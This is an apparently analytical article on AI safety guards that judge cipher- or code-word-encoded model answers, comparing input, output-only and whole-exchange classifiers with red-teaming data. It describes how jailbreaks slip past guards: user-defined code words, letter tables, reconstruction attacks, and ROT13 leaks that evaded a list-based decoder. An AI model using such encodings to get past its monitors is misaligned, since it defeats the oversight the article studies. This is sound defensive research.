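# Guards that read the whole conversation to decode and judge ciphered answers

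## What must a guard see before it can judge an encoded answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that offer one to the public often also run a guard, a separate model or program that decides whether a prompt or an answer may pass. The model whose answers the guard checks is called the guarded model. Guards exist because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets the model to answer anyway.

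Readable text is the easiest for a guard to judge, but language models can also write in a code that the user has just made up. A user can supply a letter table, a list of code words or the rules of an invented language, then ask a question and request the answer in that form. The readable message is the plaintext, its encoded form is the ciphertext, and the key is whatever a reader needs to turn ciphertext back into plaintext. When the user gives the key in the conversation, the encoding is an in-context cipher. A guard that receives only the ciphertext may be unable to read it, or may mistake it for something harmless. A guard that also receives the conversation has the key, but must still use it to decode the answer.

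### What guards take in

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a language model to classify text as safe or unsafe, and treated judging the user's prompt and judging the model's response as separate tasks. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes a later model in the series that also handles images. Its input contains a numbered list of unsafe categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, the conversation, and the format of the verdict. The verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by a list of the categories that the text violates. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) adds a middle verdict, "controversial", for text whose harm depends on context. The Qwen guard counts such text as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

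For encoded text, the guard's position matters more than its verdicts. An input classifier judges the prompt, an output-only classifier judges the answer without seeing the prompt, and an exchange classifier judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) uses different names, calling guards that run before the guarded model writes anything "pre-model guards" and those that evaluate the prompt and response together "post-model guards". By that definition, exchange classifiers are not new, since a Llama Guard model also receives the conversation when it judges a response.

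A prompt is a poor guide to the harm in an answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another language model label the 41,944 answers. The prompts' source datasets marked 53% of them as malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were labeled harmful. The prompt and answer labels matched for 50.46% of the pairs, little more than chance. Part of the gap comes from how the datasets defined "malicious", which for many prompts meant an attempt to override the model's instructions rather than a request for dangerous content. But that doesn't easily explain how much reading the answer helped. WildGuard, an open guard model tested as released, scored 0.041 from the prompt alone and 0.615 with the answer added, on a measure where guessing gives about 0.036 and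 1 is perfect.

An output-only classifier saves compute by reading the answer without the input that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of guards for the Claude models, one for inputs and one for outputs. The output guard scores the answer again at every token (a word or piece of a word) and can stop it midway. In a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average output about 600, so a guard that reads only answers has roughly a thirtieth as much text to read as one that reads the whole exchange.

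### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Guards usually base their verdicts on numerical scores. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines guards that score the labels "unsafe" and "safe" separately and block when "unsafe" scores higher. Other guards give a single harm score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the guard blocks. A harmless text that the guard blocks is a false positive, and a harmful text that it lets through is a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Users experience false positives as over-refusal, the blocking or refusing of harmless requests.

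Sharma and colleagues' results show how much protection against jailbreaks can increase refusals. They put a prototype through red-teaming, which means paid or organised attempts to break a safeguard in order to measure it. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a domain. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for practical use. A later version, built for a different set of harms, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. To keep the increase that small, the team widened its list of harmless topics, tried many combinations of thresholds, and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed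 limits.

Any guard can catch every attack by blocking everything, so a detection rate means little unless we also know how often the guard blocks harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set each system's thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of user conversations with chatbots, and then compared how well the systems withstood attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested two open guards on harmless prompts that had not been encoded, one blocked 22 percentage points more of them than the other. When harm is rare, harmless text makes up a larger share of what a guard blocks. The best guard in Mishra and colleagues' test caught 88% of the harmful answers, but a quarter of what it blocked was harmless.

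Where to set the threshold depends on which error is worse. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps programmers from sending confidential material to coding assistants, blocks whenever its classifier times out or returns garbled output, on the reasoning that a leak is irreversible and a false alarm is only an inconvenience. A public chat service that followed the same rule would block far more harmless conversations.

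### The kite that leaves at blue

Suppose a user defines "train" as "kite" and "noon" as "blue", and then asks when the train leaves. The model answers "the kite leaves at blue".

Write x for the conversation, y for the answer and k for the key, here the two definitions. Decoding is a function D that takes the answer and the key and returns the plaintext m:

m = D(y, k) = "the train leaves at noon"

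D replaces each code word with the word it stands for or, in a letter cipher, each letter with the letter it stands for. *Rashid* (2026), a framework that uses ciphers to test how models learn unfamiliar languages, defines a letter cipher as a one-to-one mapping of an alphabet onto itself. Such a mapping always has an inverse, so D only has to apply it. An output-only guard, g(y), takes only the answer as input, while an exchange guard, g(x, y), takes both x and y. In this example, k is in x.

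Suppose an input x contains a harmless question about a train and an agreement to speak in code. An input classifier has no access to the model's answer, but it can block x because of the agreement. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to block inputs that try to set up coded communication, whatever the code is for, so the train question would go unanswered.

The output-only guard receives "the kite leaves at blue" and cannot infer that it refers to a train. More training would not help, because g(y) must return the same verdict whenever y is the same. A second user might get the identical sentence after asking for a line of nonsense verse, and a third might get it after defining "ferry" as "kite" and "midnight" as "blue". The three answers are worded identically but differ in meaning, and only x distinguishes them. At best, g(y) can estimate how often such a sentence hides something harmful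 across all the conversations that might have produced it. For an ordinary-looking sentence that rate is close to zero, so a well-calibrated guard lets it pass. Lowering the threshold enough to block it would also block the nonsense verse.

Running an input classifier alongside an output-only classifier does not solve the problem, because the key is in the input, the ciphertext is in the output, and the two classifiers share only their verdicts. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced part of the weakness of its first system to this separation and replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which sees both the input and the output. Such a guard can find the definitions in x, put "train" and "noon" back into the sentence, and judge the result as a remark about a timetable. It may do this without writing out the plaintext. A guard that writes out the plaintext and then classifies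 it is a decode-then-judge guard.

### Learning the code from the page

Having k in x helps only if the guard can use it, which requires in-context learning, the ability to pick up a rule from the text at hand without any change to the model's trained parameters. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested for this ability in *ICL CIPHERS* by replacing some of the words in worked examples with unrelated ones. In one condition the replacement was fixed, so that "school" became "apple" every time. In the other, each occurrence got a random substitute, which left no rule to learn. The models were not told the rule. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged the sentiment of product reviews correctly 72.3% of the time under the fixed code and 64.7% under the random one. Gaps on the other tasks were mostly smaller, and in two of the sixteen pairings of model and task, accuracy was slightly higher under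 the random code. The models learned some of the code from the examples alone, but not much.

The kite user states the rule outright, which makes decoding easier. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested nearly the same situation by telling Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, to interpret one word as another and then giving it a sentence to complete. Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59% where the definition called for it, and the probability of the ordinary word fell from 18% to 2%.

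However, one more sentence between the definition and the test could weaken or reverse the definition's effect, even when nothing linked the two. In the example, a passing remark that uses "train" in its normal sense would tend to pull the model back to saying "train", while a remark about a real kite would weaken the code without undoing it. The experiment tested one fairly small model on its next word, with no room to reason, so the results may not apply to stronger systems. It also measured which word the model produced, which is not quite the same as how the model understood the word. In *WinoDict* (2022), models appeared to have more trouble with a familiar word given a new meaning than with an invented word, perhaps because the familiar spelling distracted them. Code words are also familiar words with new meanings, and a guard has to keep applying the user's definitions through everything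 else in the conversation.

### Where the key lies

For a guard, the most useful way to sort encodings is by where the key is. The key can be public, in the conversation, or held by someone elsewhere. The table shows the timetable sentence in each case.

| Where the key lies | The answer y | What g(y) can make of it | What x adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public standard (base64) | dGhlIHRyYWluIGxlYXZlcyBhdCBub29u | The full plaintext, if the guard knows the standard | Nothing needed for decoding |
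| Conversation, as a letter table | qxm qbzow cmzjmu zq wkkw | Visibly not English | The table |
| Conversation, as code words | the kite leaves at blue | An odd but ordinary sentence | The two definitions |
| Elsewhere | the kite leaves at blue | An odd but ordinary sentence | The question, but no key |

Base64 is a standard way of writing any data in 64 common characters. Anyone can reverse it, so the guard doesn't need the conversation to decode it, and Cunningham and colleagues note that many ways of disguising an answer are like this. A guard that can't read base64 is at fault, since all the information is in the answer y.

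A private letter table hides a message's content from an output-only guard, but not its existence. Sharma and colleagues exploited this in a simple baseline version of their output guard, which they instructed to flag any response that was unintelligible or written in a cipher or new language. Guards do not do this unless they are built to. When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard harmful requests in real ciphers, neither blocked more than 2 in 100, although this test used encoded prompts, not encoded answers.

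Code words are the hardest case for an output-only guard because the ciphertext looks like ordinary prose, with intact grammar and no strange characters to flag. Cunningham and colleagues report that red teamers had models refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and a guard should ordinarily pass an answer about food flavorings.

In "the kite leaves at blue", a colour stands where a time belongs, so a careful reader might guess that "blue" is an hour and "kite" is something that runs to a schedule. Sharma and colleagues instruct their comparison guard to be suspicious in this way, giving the example of a cake recipe in which the cake is obviously a weapon. A long technical answer gives more such hints than a five-word one, because its quantities and procedures have to fit the thing they are really about. From these hints a guard can tell that words have been swapped, but seldom what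 the original words were. The kite could equally be a train or a ferry.

If the key is outside the conversation, reading the conversation is no longer enough to decode the answer. The guarded model needs the key to write the answer, so the key must be somewhere the model can reach and the guard cannot, such as an earlier session. The exchange guard may still learn from x that the user asked about departures, which narrows its guesses. This differs from a lossy encoding, in which several plaintexts give the same ciphertext. If the user had defined both "train" and "ferry" as "kite", even a guard with the complete key could not tell which of them leaves at noon.

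## How does a classifier that reads the whole exchange work, and how much does it help?

Anthropic has published the main evidence on how much a guard gains by reading an answer together with the conversation. It red-teamed its 2025 input classifier and output-only classifier, used as a pair; the exchange classifier it presented as their replacement in January 2026; and two versions of the exchange classifier that use less compute.

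### The 2025 pair

To train the two classifiers, Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that name forbidden and permitted topics. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each topic, and the team made more examples by paraphrasing, translating and disguising these. Adding the examples about permitted topics improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%.

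The input classifier is a language model. Its prompt is a template containing the conversation so far and a question about whether any turn breaks the rules, and the model gives its verdict as the next word. "Input" is a slightly misleading name, because the template includes the guarded model's past answers as well as the user's messages, and leaves out only the answer still to come.

The output classifier has to keep pace with the guarded model as it writes. It has an extra layer that converts its internal state after each token into a score, p_t, which estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Nobody can take back text that the user has already seen, so the highest score at any point decides the outcome:

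stop if max(p_1, …, p_t) > threshold

Early in training, every token's score counts, which keeps learning stable, and the weight then shifts gradually to the running maximum. Sharma and colleagues found that the fill-in-the-verdict design was more accurate for both guards, but they used token scores for the output guard because these are simpler to run on a stream.

A guard that stops an answer midway can still let harmful text through. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the text released before the cut was already harmful. During red-teaming, a deployment error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output guard had flagged an answer. For a while this looked like a universal jailbreak, although the classifier had worked correctly.

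On jailbreaks held out of training, the improved pair of classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate, or about 19 of the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations sampled. Refusals rose more on harmless chemistry conversations, where the pair blocked a further 3.4% that the model itself would have answered.

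The input classifier provided most of the protection and used most of the compute. On a sample of red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both guards. Based on the average lengths of Claude.ai prompts and answers, the input classifier read about 97% of the tokens.

### Why two verdicts are not one

The pair blocks an exchange if either guard objects. Write f for the input classifier, g for the output-only classifier, and a and b for their thresholds:

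block if f(x) > a or g(y) > b

No part of this rule depends on x and y together. Suppose an operator wants to keep train times private but is willing to share ferry times. One user defines "kite" as train and "lantern" as ferry, another swaps the definitions, and each asks the model for one of the two departure times.

| Definitions in the prompt | "the kite leaves at blue" | "the lantern leaves at blue" |
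|---|---|---|
| kite = train, lantern = ferry | Train time, forbidden | Ferry time, allowed |
| kite = ferry, lantern = train | Ferry time, allowed | Train time, forbidden |

Each of the two prompts can lead to an allowed answer or a forbidden one, and each of the two answers is allowed after one prompt and forbidden after the other. If one guard reads only the prompt and another reads only the answer, they have to block at least three of the four exchanges to stop both leaks, whatever their thresholds or training. At least one harmless user is therefore blocked. A guard that computes a single score from the prompt and answer together can block exactly the two forbidden exchanges.

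Real pairs of filters also perform unevenly when part of a conversation is in code. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published jailbreak methods against six safety filters. Five of the filters checked the prompt and then the answer on its own, and an attack passed only if both checks missed it. One method encrypts the request and puts the means of decrypting it in the same prompt. As with an in-context cipher, the key is in the conversation, but the request is encrypted and the answer is not.

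With GPT-4o as the guarded model, the OpenAI moderation service flagged 10% of these encrypted prompts and 59% of the answers, and 41% of the attacks passed both checks. Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers. If its misses at the two stages had been independent, about 9% of the attacks would have passed both checks, but 13% did, so it was more likely to miss an answer when it had missed the prompt. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, flagged 97% of the prompts and let 2% of the attacks pass.

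These figures don't show that the successful filters could decode the requests. InjecGuard, a small classifier for spotting manipulative prompts, flagged every encrypted request but only 47% of harmful requests in plain language, so it was probably reacting to the format. PromptGuard also flagged every encrypted request, along with every harmless prompt in the comparison set. The 417 harmless prompts that Xin and colleagues used to measure false positives were ordinary text, and o3 flagged 14% of them. Without harmless encrypted prompts, we can't tell how much of o3's 97% came from decoding the request and how much from flagging anything encrypted.

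A filter that reads only answers can miss many jailbreaks even without ciphers. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares several defences on a strengthened set of jailbreaks, and the output-only defence caught 47.3% of them.

### Scoring the answer in context

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. If the prompt passes, the guarded model starts to answer, and the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the conversation and all earlier batches. In the notation above, it computes f(x), then f(x, y_1), then f(x, y_1 y_2) and so on, where y_1 and y_2 are successive batches. It can stop the answer after any batch.

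For a prompt and answer of average length on Claude.ai, a guard that reread the prompt with every batch of 50 answer tokens would run 12 checks and process over 230,000 tokens to judge 600. Prompt caching avoids most of this work. A language model reads from left to right, and its internal results for a token do not depend on later tokens, so the guard can store its results for the prompt and process only the new tokens in each batch.

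Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on the answer as well as the prompt, rather than training a model specially for the job. The 2025 template already covered turns by either speaker, including unfinished ones, so the main change was when the guard ran.

Besides disguised answers, the exchange classifier was meant to address the old pair of classifiers' weakness to reconstruction attacks, in which the user scatters a request through a long, otherwise harmless text so that the input classifier misses it. The exchange classifier can still catch the request once the model starts to answer, because the answer often begins by putting the scattered pieces back together.

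### Two vulnerabilities against thirteen

Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The largest payouts ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against a checklist drawn from what a model without safeguards had written, and an answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half that model's score. A strategy that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

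The old pair had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about 19 per million, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, or about 9 per million. Both systems refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In live traffic, the exchange classifier refused less often than the pair, 0.038% of queries against 0.073%.

Two is a very small number, though. Suppose the two systems were equally strong. The 15 vulnerabilities would then fall on them in proportion to the queries each received, and each one would have a 24.5% chance (226 in 921) of falling on the exchange classifier. The chance that two or fewer of the 15 would do so is

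P(X ≤ 2) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15−k), for k = 0, 1, 2
≈ 0.25

So a gap at least this favourable would turn up about one time in four even if the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair. The 95% interval for its vulnerability rate runs from about a twentieth of the old pair's rate to about twice it. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats queries as independent, while one skilled red-teamer may send thousands of related ones.

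The results are similar for attacks that answered all eight questions. Red-teamers found four against the pair and one against the exchange classifier, but the gap is much smaller per million queries, at 5.8 and 4.4. The difference in time is larger, at 27 hours on average for the four attacks and 100 hours for the one, but red-teamers reported these hours themselves and the second figure comes from a single attack.

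The two systems also differ in more than the guard's view of the prompt. A model smaller than Haiku read the answers in the old pair, and Haiku read them in the new system. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, so some of the gain may come from the larger model rather than from the added context. A fairer test would have compared the exchange classifier with an output-only classifier of the same size.

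The guarded models differed too, with the pair protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protecting the newer Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the 2025 results showed that the classifiers, not the guarded model's own training, did most to stop attacks. That is reasonable for plain text but less convincing for ciphers, because the guarded model has to write in the code and its answers can get much worse when it does. Opus 4 may cope better with codes, which would give red-teamers more answers that pass the grading and make the exchange classifier's job harder, but it may also refuse more readily, which would make the job easier.

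Compute rose by 50% compared with the pair. The researchers attribute this to the larger model that now reads the answers. But an average answer is only about 3% of an exchange, so reading it once could hardly increase compute by half. Part of the increase may come from going back to the cached prompt for each batch, since reusing cached text still takes a little compute.

### A cheap guard in front of an expensive one

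Nearly all conversations are harmless, so checking each one carefully wastes most of the effort. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. A small model checks everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to a larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, which decides whether to block it. Many false alarms from the small model are acceptable because each one only leads to a second check. The small model costs about a third as much to run as the larger one and passes on roughly 10% of traffic.

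The cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from the newer large classifier and engineering improvements, which together cut the cost to a third even without the two-stage design. Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier, though they needed only 33 hours on average to find one.

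The cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. If the small model doesn't flag a coded answer that appears to be about a kite, the cascade misses it, even when the larger model could have decoded it. This problem may be worse in cascades whose first stage only sorts by topic. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this approach to OpenAI, describing a fast classifier that first decides whether the content relates to biology. An answer that never mentions biology in plain words might not reach the second stage.

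No participant in the bounty programme found a strategy that got past the cascade on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If the same kind of bounty finds no such strategy against a later system, that is therefore only limited evidence that none exists.

The production version replaces the small model with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it produces a long list of numbers at each token, called activations, which represent what it has processed so far. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a harm score:

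p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t denotes the activations at token t, W and b are weights learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe that reads every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard based on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

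The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, and many harmful exchanges begin innocently. Training the probe to label every token of such an exchange harmful would teach it to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm, and gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, although it flagged more harmless science questions.

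When the probe's score passes a threshold, Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic also claims that attackers find a model's internal states harder to manipulate than its answers. The test on recorded exchanges is little evidence for or against this claim, because the red-teamers in those exchanges were not trying to fool a probe.

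Red-teaming of the full production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, is better evidence. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, participants made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. The table compares all four systems. Its intervals assume vulnerabilities are independent rare events.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) | Compute (pair = 100) | Refusals in live traffic |
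|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pair | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

All the intervals overlap. Together, the three systems that read prompt and answer had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no stronger than the pair, they would do this well a little under 5% of the time. That is better evidence than the two vulnerabilities provide, but the comparison is looser because, for the cascade and the production system, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, changed the payments, and gave red-teamers sample questions with their marking schemes. The sample questions would tend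 to make attacks easier to find, so the later systems may be somewhat better than their rates suggest.

The evidence for the savings is much stronger. The production system uses 3.5% of the pair's compute, which Anthropic estimates is about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier and refuses 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from a different set of classifiers with its own rules and thresholds. Compared with the pair in the table, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third.

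Other systems in 2026 are built similarly. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Opus 5 run a probe on all traffic and send flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layered safeguards that combine refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and detection after the fact. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations, and for GPT-6 Astra it worked on safeguards that handle context across conversations, which could help when the key to a code is in an earlier conversation.

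### Reading a code or recognising one

None of the guards that Anthropic tested has a decoding step. The exchange classifier could give the kite conversation a high score in two ways. It could use the definitions to decode the answer as a train time and flag that. Or it could detect that the user has set up a code and flag the code, whatever the answer says.

There are good reasons to suspect that much of the exchange classifier's benefit comes from recognizing attempts to use a code, rather than from interpreting encoded answers. It is the old input classifier under another name, and Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to block attempts to set up coded communication. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar explanation for its expected success against reconstruction attacks: as the guarded model reassembles the pieces, the text starts to look like the ciphers that input classifiers learn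 to block. The exchange classifier also scores the prompt before the answer exists, so a user who openly supplies a letter table may be blocked before the model writes an encoded answer. Only codes that get past this check, such as those hidden in riddles or innocent-looking substitutions, test whether the guard can interpret an answer.

Anthropic reports that the exchange classifier identifies answers in the "food flavorings" attacks more easily when it also has the prompt that gave the term its second meaning. This suggests that the classifier interprets the code to some extent, which is plausible because it is itself a language model and can follow a definition. But a prompt that gives reagents a second name is suspicious in itself, so a guard could flag the exchange without connecting a particular flavoring to a particular chemical.

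The red-teaming results don't show whether the guard decodes ciphered answers or blocks everything in code. They combine every kind of attack into one count, with no separate figure for ciphers, and every target question is harmful. Either kind of guard would stop a harmful answer in cipher. They would differ on a harmless one, such as a ferry time in code, which a guard that decodes would let through and a guard that blocks every code would not. The low refusal rate in live traffic doesn't distinguish them either. Few ordinary users are likely to write in a private code, so a guard that blocked every coded exchange could still refuse only 0.05% of queries.

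## How can a guard decode an answer before judging it?

If a guard writes out the decoded answer before judging it, an auditor can more easily tell whether it has read the code, by comparing the plaintext with the answer. The decoder's accuracy then limits how well the guard can judge. Published decoders range from tools that handle a short list of standard encodings to language models that rewrite whatever they receive. Most work on prompts, so a guard for ciphered answers has to adapt their methods.

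### Undoing the encodings on a list

The simplest decoder is a program with a fixed list of decoding functions, d_1 to d_n. It applies each one to the text and sends every result to the judge:

block if g(y) > t or g(d_1(y)) > t or … or g(d_n(y)) > t

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested a guard of this type on a GPT-4o agent, a language model that acts through software tools. The agent held a secret token and read web pages, some of which contained an attacker's instructions to send the token elsewhere. The guard checked every outgoing message for the token. Its first version looked for the exact string, so it did little when the attacker asked for the token in another form. Over 120 attempts in six forms, including the plain one, the token leaked 56.7% of the time without a guard and 50.0% with this one. The second version removed separators, decoded Base64 and hexadecimal,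 and restored reversed text, which cut leaks to zero.

Rahman and Kim then tried three encodings that the second version could not undo. The guard stopped none of the leaks, and the token got out in 33.3% of attempts, as often as with no guard. All of the leaks used ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and every ROT13 attempt succeeded. The other two encodings leaked nothing for reasons unrelated to the guard. GPT-4o could not write one of them correctly even when asked directly, and did not use the other in this setting. The 33.3% therefore depends on which encodings the researchers chose.

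That guard also had an easier task than judging an answer, because it was looking for one known string and could recognise a correct decoding at once. A chat service's guard does not have the harmful text in advance. Rahman and Kim recommend limiting where the agent can send data, which works however the attacker encodes the secret. That does not help a chat service, which always sends its answers to the user who asked.

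*Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, has a similar clean-up step for disguised spelling. It replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets, closes up spaced-out words, and turns digits back into the letters they stand for. On 520 test prompts, lookalike letters changed 5.5% of the classifier's predictions, and the clean-up reduced this to zero. For digits used as letters, the figure fell from 7.1% to 2.4%. But the researchers applied the disguises themselves and call the test "a partly closed loop".

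Encodings can also be nested, so that undoing one reveals another. *CASHEWS* (2026), a tool that prepares source code for a language model to check for malware, decodes whatever it recognises, puts the result back into the code, and repeats until it finds nothing more to decode or reaches a set limit. The limit matters for a guard too, since otherwise a user could keep it busy indefinitely by adding more layers.

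The list, however long, cannot include a code that a user invents during the conversation, such as "kite" for "train".

### Trying every key

When a cipher has few possible keys, a guard can try them all. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), from a project with Transurban, a toll-road operator that runs a customer-service chatbot, puts a decoding layer in front of Llama Guard 3. The layer first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, a language detector checks whether the text is Zulu, and if so, Google's translation service turns it into English. Otherwise, the layer treats the text as a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places. It tries all 26 shifts and keeps the result that looks like English.

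Trying all 26 shifts would not decode either version of the timetable answer. "The kite leaves at blue" is already English, so the search would stop at a shift of zero and pass the sentence on unchanged. The letter-table version, "qxm qbzow czmjmu zq wkkw", doesn't use a single shift, so no attempt would produce English. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, possible letter tables, far too many to try one by one.

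To test the system, Yang and colleagues applied ten published jailbreak methods to 1,879 harmful requests, giving 18,790 prompts. Three methods hid the request in Base64, a Caesar cipher or Zulu, and the other seven used misleading wording or program code. The team also fine-tuned Llama Guard on 940 of these prompts, training a number of parameters equal to about 0.05% of the model's total.

| Configuration | Jailbreak prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked (approximate) |
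|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With the decoding layer | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

The paper doesn't give the last column directly, so it is calculated here from the paper's combined score, which is the geometric mean of the share of attacks blocked and the share of harmless prompts let through.

The full system raised Llama Guard's block rate from 2.55% to 98.74% on Base64, from 4.84% to 84.91% on the Caesar cipher, and from 32.73% to 76.33% on Zulu. But most of the overall gain came from fine-tuning, and adding the decoding layer to the fine-tuned guard raised the block rate by only 1.74 points. The paper gives the full system's block rate as 92.09% in one place and 94.05% in others, a discrepancy larger than that gain. It is also unclear which prompts the result covers, because the stated split leaves 15,032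 for testing but the results section refers to all 18,790.

The fine-tuned guard did surprisingly well without a decoder. The three hidden types made up 30% of the prompts. Even if the guard caught every prompt of the other seven types, reaching 92.31% overall would require it to catch this share of the hidden ones:

(92.31 − 70) / 30 ≈ 74%

Before fine-tuning, Llama Guard caught fewer than 1 in 20 of the Base64 and Caesar prompts. The 940 training examples were all attacks labeled "unsafe", so they probably taught the model to treat text that looks encoded as unsafe rather than to decode Base64. The false-alarm test couldn't reveal this, because its 2,000 harmless prompts were ordinary, unencoded instructions.

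The decoding layer added only 37.7 milliseconds to a check that took 333 milliseconds. Almost all of that extra time went to the Caesar search, which runs the language detector after every shift.

### A language model as the decoder

A language model can decode without a list of encodings. The guarded model is a natural choice of decoder, because a disguised request works only if that model can understand it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Blind, Not Weak*, 2026) tested this with five guards and two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways. Five of the disguises used text, including Base64, formal logic and program code, and six put the request in an image.

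Before the guard runs, the guarded model transcribes any text in the image, then restates the request in plain language in one or two sentences. In the second step, the model is instructed not to answer the request, because the decoder could otherwise be used to get a harmful answer. The guard judges the restated request, and if it passes, the guarded model answers the original request.

Text-only guards blocked none of the requests in images without a transcript and 67% to 90% with one. A separate run with the WildGuard guard tested each step on its own. WildGuard blocked 9% of the harmful image requests with no transcript and 92% with the raw transcript. It blocked 42% when the model reworded the transcript without decoding it, and 69% when the model decoded it.

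So decoding was better than rewording, but worse than leaving the transcript alone. The raw transcript kept 79.6% of the original request's content words, the decoded version 39.6%, and the reworded version 25.0%. A short restatement can leave out the words a guard relies on to detect harm.

The loss is clearest with program code. The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text and 43.4% of the same requests inside a piece of code, but only 18% to 27% after decoding. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of the requests inside code in their raw form, but only 21% after decoding.

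Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore had the guard also judge the text before decoding, and block the request if it flagged either version. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of the eleven disguises worked, because a determined user can try them all. The table shows their results for two guards protecting Qwen2.5-VL, which refused 25.8% of the harmless prompts without a guard.

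| Guard | What it judges | Harmful requests that got through in at least one disguise | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Original input | 77% | 48.2% |
| WildGuard | Decoded text | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard | Decoded and undecoded text | 43% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original input | 66% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Decoded text | 78% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Decoded and undecoded text | 49% | 35.5% |

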